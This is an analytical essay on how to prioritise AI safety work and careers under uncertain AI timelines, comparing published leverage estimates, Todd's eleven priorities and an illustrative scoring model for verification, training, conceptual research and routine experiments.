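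The more likely AI is to arrive early, the better a slow project has to be to be worth choosing. If the chance that AI arrives within five years is 20%, a five-year project has to be 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative. At 50% it has to be twice as good, and at 80% five times as good. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord says that a loss of 20% or even 50% hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. His arithmetic is right, but few people can honestly expect a tenfold advantage from their own five-year plan.

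These forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown. Work that is useful only during a delay should be judged by the later dates that would apply if the delay happened. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 without a slowdown can therefore spend next year preparing for a ten-year treaty without contradiction.

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it has no fallback in case events take longer. This seems a fair test for a whole field's plans, but it would be too strict for one person's.

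### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

A date's probability and its leverage both matter. Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived on that date. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* (MacAskill and Mia Taylor, January 2026) compares the leverage of three possible dates for fully automated AI research.

If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will almost certainly be responsible, and governments will have done little to prepare. If automation takes until 2035, officials and businesses will have had a decade to get used to AI, and China may be ahead. If it takes until 2045, MacAskill and Taylor think China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and they expect slower progress afterward.

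They then estimated how good the future would be in each case if AI did not take over, because preventing a takeover is worth more when the future without one would be better. On their scale, 0 is the value of a future after an AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The note also appears as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which shows the estimates side by side.

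| Automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate | Work with the most leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 | Preventing AI takeover, for experts who can start now |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 | Preventing AI takeover, for funders |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 | Improving the future if there is no takeover |

Each estimate multiplies four probabilities. For 2027, Taylor gets 21% from a 76% chance that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, a 97% chance of avoiding other catastrophes, a 57% chance that people with good enough values are in charge, and a 50% chance that they don't then go wrong through bad reasoning or failed bargains.

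Dividing the 2035 estimates by the 2027 ones gives about 1.3 for Taylor and 1.5 for MacAskill. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore aim at 2027 only if the same effort would cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers plausibly can, since so few people are working on the problem now. The case for aiming at 2027 is weaker for funders, because nobody can hire and train enough people in a year to spend tens of billions of dollars well. MacAskill and Taylor cite past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community, a movement that supports much of this work. Over nine years, that growth would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5.

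Their order depends heavily on one political judgement, that a future dominated by China would be much worse than one dominated by the United States. This is the main reason why 2045 scores so low. They also warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 on top. (Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, though the order stays the same.)

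They expect a late arrival to be gentle, partly because a late date would mean that AI had turned out to be hard to improve. That reasoning may not apply if AI arrives late only because governments held it back. It may still be easy to improve, and progress could be very fast once the restrictions end.

### Two years of study or two years of work

A career choice shows how sensitive such reasoning can be. In the newsletter Multiplier, Levin (2026) considers someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable until the end of 2036 and would make no difference after that.

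Levin weights each period by how important its decisions will be, using rough figures that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed, and by how much one person could influence those decisions. Early work has more influence in this calculation because fewer people are doing it and it is easier to tell which companies and officials matter.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Influence per person | Share after adjustment |
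|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the adjustment for influence, starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree ranks slightly higher. With the adjustment, starting at once scores 87 and taking the degree scores 60.

Starting work is better than taking the degree if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the influence of work in the following years. Levin's figure is 3, but it comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says it may be totally wrong. Even if the true figure were half that, the advice would still be to start work. The degree is the better choice for someone who thinks early work has no special influence, and no forecast of AI progress will settle whether they are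 right.

### Todd's eleven priorities

Another way to deal with unknown dates is to look for work that seems good whichever forecast is right. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many different views. From these he picks the ones that receive the least attention for the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous situations. He ends up with eleven:

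1. Speed up alignment and control research before AI itself accelerates.
2. Find out what AI can already do, through outside testing and tracking of computing power.
3. Agree on red lines and emergency plans, including an off switch.
4. Prepare for an international slowdown.
5. Keep a balance of power while working towards a bargain to share the benefits.
6. Secure the AI companies against theft.
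7. Remove the worst risks from engineered pandemics.
8. Prepare for later problems, such as digital minds and space.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of these.
10. Raise public awareness and train more people.
11. Improve the list.

Todd numbers his items but doesn't say that the order is a ranking. One reason to put alignment early, though, is that the AI systems that exist when progress accelerates will help build and align the next ones. The last three items are ways of getting more out of the others. Verification appears under the fourth item.

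When nobody trusts anyone else's probabilities, it makes sense to choose measures that many people accept. For example, people who want a permanent halt and people who want to beat China can both support better security. But this method tends to exclude bold measures, such as an immediate halt, that would be best if one view were right. Todd himself warns that any item could make things worse.

The list also doesn't show which parts of each item people should do themselves. "Alignment and control research" includes both designing new tests, which still needs human judgement, and running routine training experiments, which people can leave to AI agents.

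### A score for four kinds of work

A simple score can take account of that difference:

score = stakes × chance the result is needed before AI can supply it × chance of finishing in time

Stakes are scored from 0 to 10. All the inputs in this table are invented to show how the method works, and readers who disagree with them can replace them with their own.

| Work | Stakes | Needed before AI can supply it | Finished in 6 months | Finished in 2 years | Finished in 10 years |
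|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification equipment | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Training people to direct and check AI research | 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Conceptual alignment research | 9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Routine experiments | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

For verification equipment in a two-year delay, the score is 8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 3.84. The others follow in the same way.

| Work | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years |
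|---|---|---|---|
| Verification equipment | 0.64 | **3.84** | **5.76** |
| Training people to direct and check AI research | **2.94** | 3.78 | 3.99 |
| Conceptual alignment research | 0.23 | 0.68 | 2.25 |
| Routine experiments | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Training people ranks first by a wide margin if the delay is six months, because engineers could hardly finish the verification equipment in that time. Verification ranks first in the two longer delays. Conceptual research has the highest stakes, but it scores poorly if the delay is short because people would probably not finish it. Routine experiments score low at every delay length, even though people would almost certainly finish them, because AI can supply the results.

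The two-year result is practically a tie. If the chance of finishing verification equipment in two years is 0.5 instead of 0.6, verification's score falls to 3.2 and training ranks first. The order changes at about 0.59, and nobody can estimate the progress of an engineering project that precisely. The other two results are much less sensitive to the estimates. Verification would tie with training at six months only if its chance of being ready by then were 0.46, and training would tie with verification at ten years only if its stakes were almost 8.7.

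Suppose AI turns out to be poor at forming concepts, so the chance of needing human conceptual research rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Conceptual research then scores 4.05 at ten years, just ahead of training, but still ranks last at six months.

The biggest change comes from a halt that switches off most existing AI and leaves the routine experiments to people. If the chance that these experiments are needed before AI can do them rises from 0.1 to 0.9, they score 4.05 at six months and 4.28 at two years, ranking first in both cases. Training people to direct AI research would also lose most of its value, since there would be little AI research to direct. It therefore makes sense to find out what kind of delay is likely before refining the other numbers.

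### Averaging over delays of different lengths

Someone who doesn't know how long a delay will last can weight each of the three columns by the probability of its delay. With a 50% chance of six months, 30% of two years and 20% of ten years, training averages 3.40, verification 2.62, conceptual research 0.77 and routine experiments 0.47.

Training and verification, the two leading candidates, are almost equal at two years, so their ranking depends on how likely the six-month and ten-year delays are. Training is ahead by 2.30 points at six months, and verification by 1.77 points at ten years. Verification comes first on average only if a ten-year delay is more than about 1.3 times as likely as a six-month one.

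Reasonable people can fall on either side of that line. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this will take less than a year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. He is forecasting AI progress, not delays, but the forecast also concerns how long people might have useful AI help before superhuman systems arrive. If we treat anything under a year as six months, one to four years as two years, and anything longer as ten years, verification averages 4.00 and training 3.68.

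### What the score leaves out

The score counts unfinished work as zero, but a register of chips or a trained inspector is useful even if the rest of the verification system isn't ready. If every unfinished project instead keeps 30% of its full value, verification rises to 4.61 in a two-year delay and training only to 3.91, so they are no longer tied. Conceptual research gains the most in proportion, from 0.68 to 1.82. That gain is doubtful, because half a theory of deception may not help anyone decide whether a model is safe.

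Some work also makes other work more valuable. If working verification extended a two-year delay to ten years, the other three kinds of work would gain a combined 1.81 points, nearly all of it in conceptual research. The person who sets the stakes may already have included this gain, in which case adding it again would count it twice.

The score cannot go below zero, although some safety work can do harm by speeding up AI capabilities. People who learn to direct AI research can use that skill to build stronger systems. If a third of them did so, and each did as much harm as one of the others did good, the net benefit of training would fall by two-thirds. Its six-month score would drop to 0.98, still ahead of verification, but its two-year score would be only 1.26. Where the graduates go to work therefore matters a lot to anyone funding such training.

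For every delay, the table also uses the same probability that people will need a result before AI can supply it. That probability should fall in a long slowdown under a rising ceiling, but not in a halt.

Perhaps the most important thing the score omits is diminishing returns. It rates a whole project and doesn't show what the next person would add. The first ten people who work on verification will probably achieve more than the tenth group of ten. Todd estimates that only tens of people work on problems such as digital minds and space governance, while thousands work on his eleven priorities combined. For the next person, a topic with a modest score and almost no workers can be a better choice than the topic with the highest score.

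### A whole field and one person

A group should divide its effort among the tasks because each has diminishing returns. Suppose each extra worker's contribution is proportional to a task's score and inversely proportional to the number of people on it, including that worker. A group of 100 then does best by dividing people in proportion to the scores. With the first set of averages, 47 would train people to direct and check AI research, 36 would work on verification, 11 on conceptual research and 6 on routine experiments. Moving all 100 to training would be much worse, because the last person would add only a hundredth as much as the first.

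A portfolio like this also protects the group against being wrong about the date. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, though he doesn't think each individual has to cover every period. People who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or reach a senior position over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. They may feel foolish if it does, but that wouldn't mean the decision was wrong when they made it.

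One person out of 100 hardly changes how crowded a task is, so dividing one career among four tasks adds almost no diversity. It also uses up a lot of time, because each task takes months or years to learn. It's better for an individual to specialise according to comparative advantage, which means choosing the task where they give up the least by not doing something else.

As a hypothetical example, an engineer could do 6 units of training work or 3 of verification work in a year, and a diplomat could do 1 of training or 2 of verification. If each divides the year equally, together they produce 3.5 units of training and 2.5 of verification. If the diplomat does only verification and the engineer spends three-quarters of the year on training, they produce 4.5 and 2.75, which is more of both. The diplomat should therefore work on verification, even though the engineer is better at it and even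 if training has the higher score.

This works only if people know what the others are doing. If a thousand people all chose the top item from the same ranking, nobody would be left to build the verification equipment. Funders and career advisers can see more of the field than any applicant can, and Ord asks them to think about the whole portfolio. They could usefully publish a count of how many people already do each kind of work, so that the next person can see where the gaps are.
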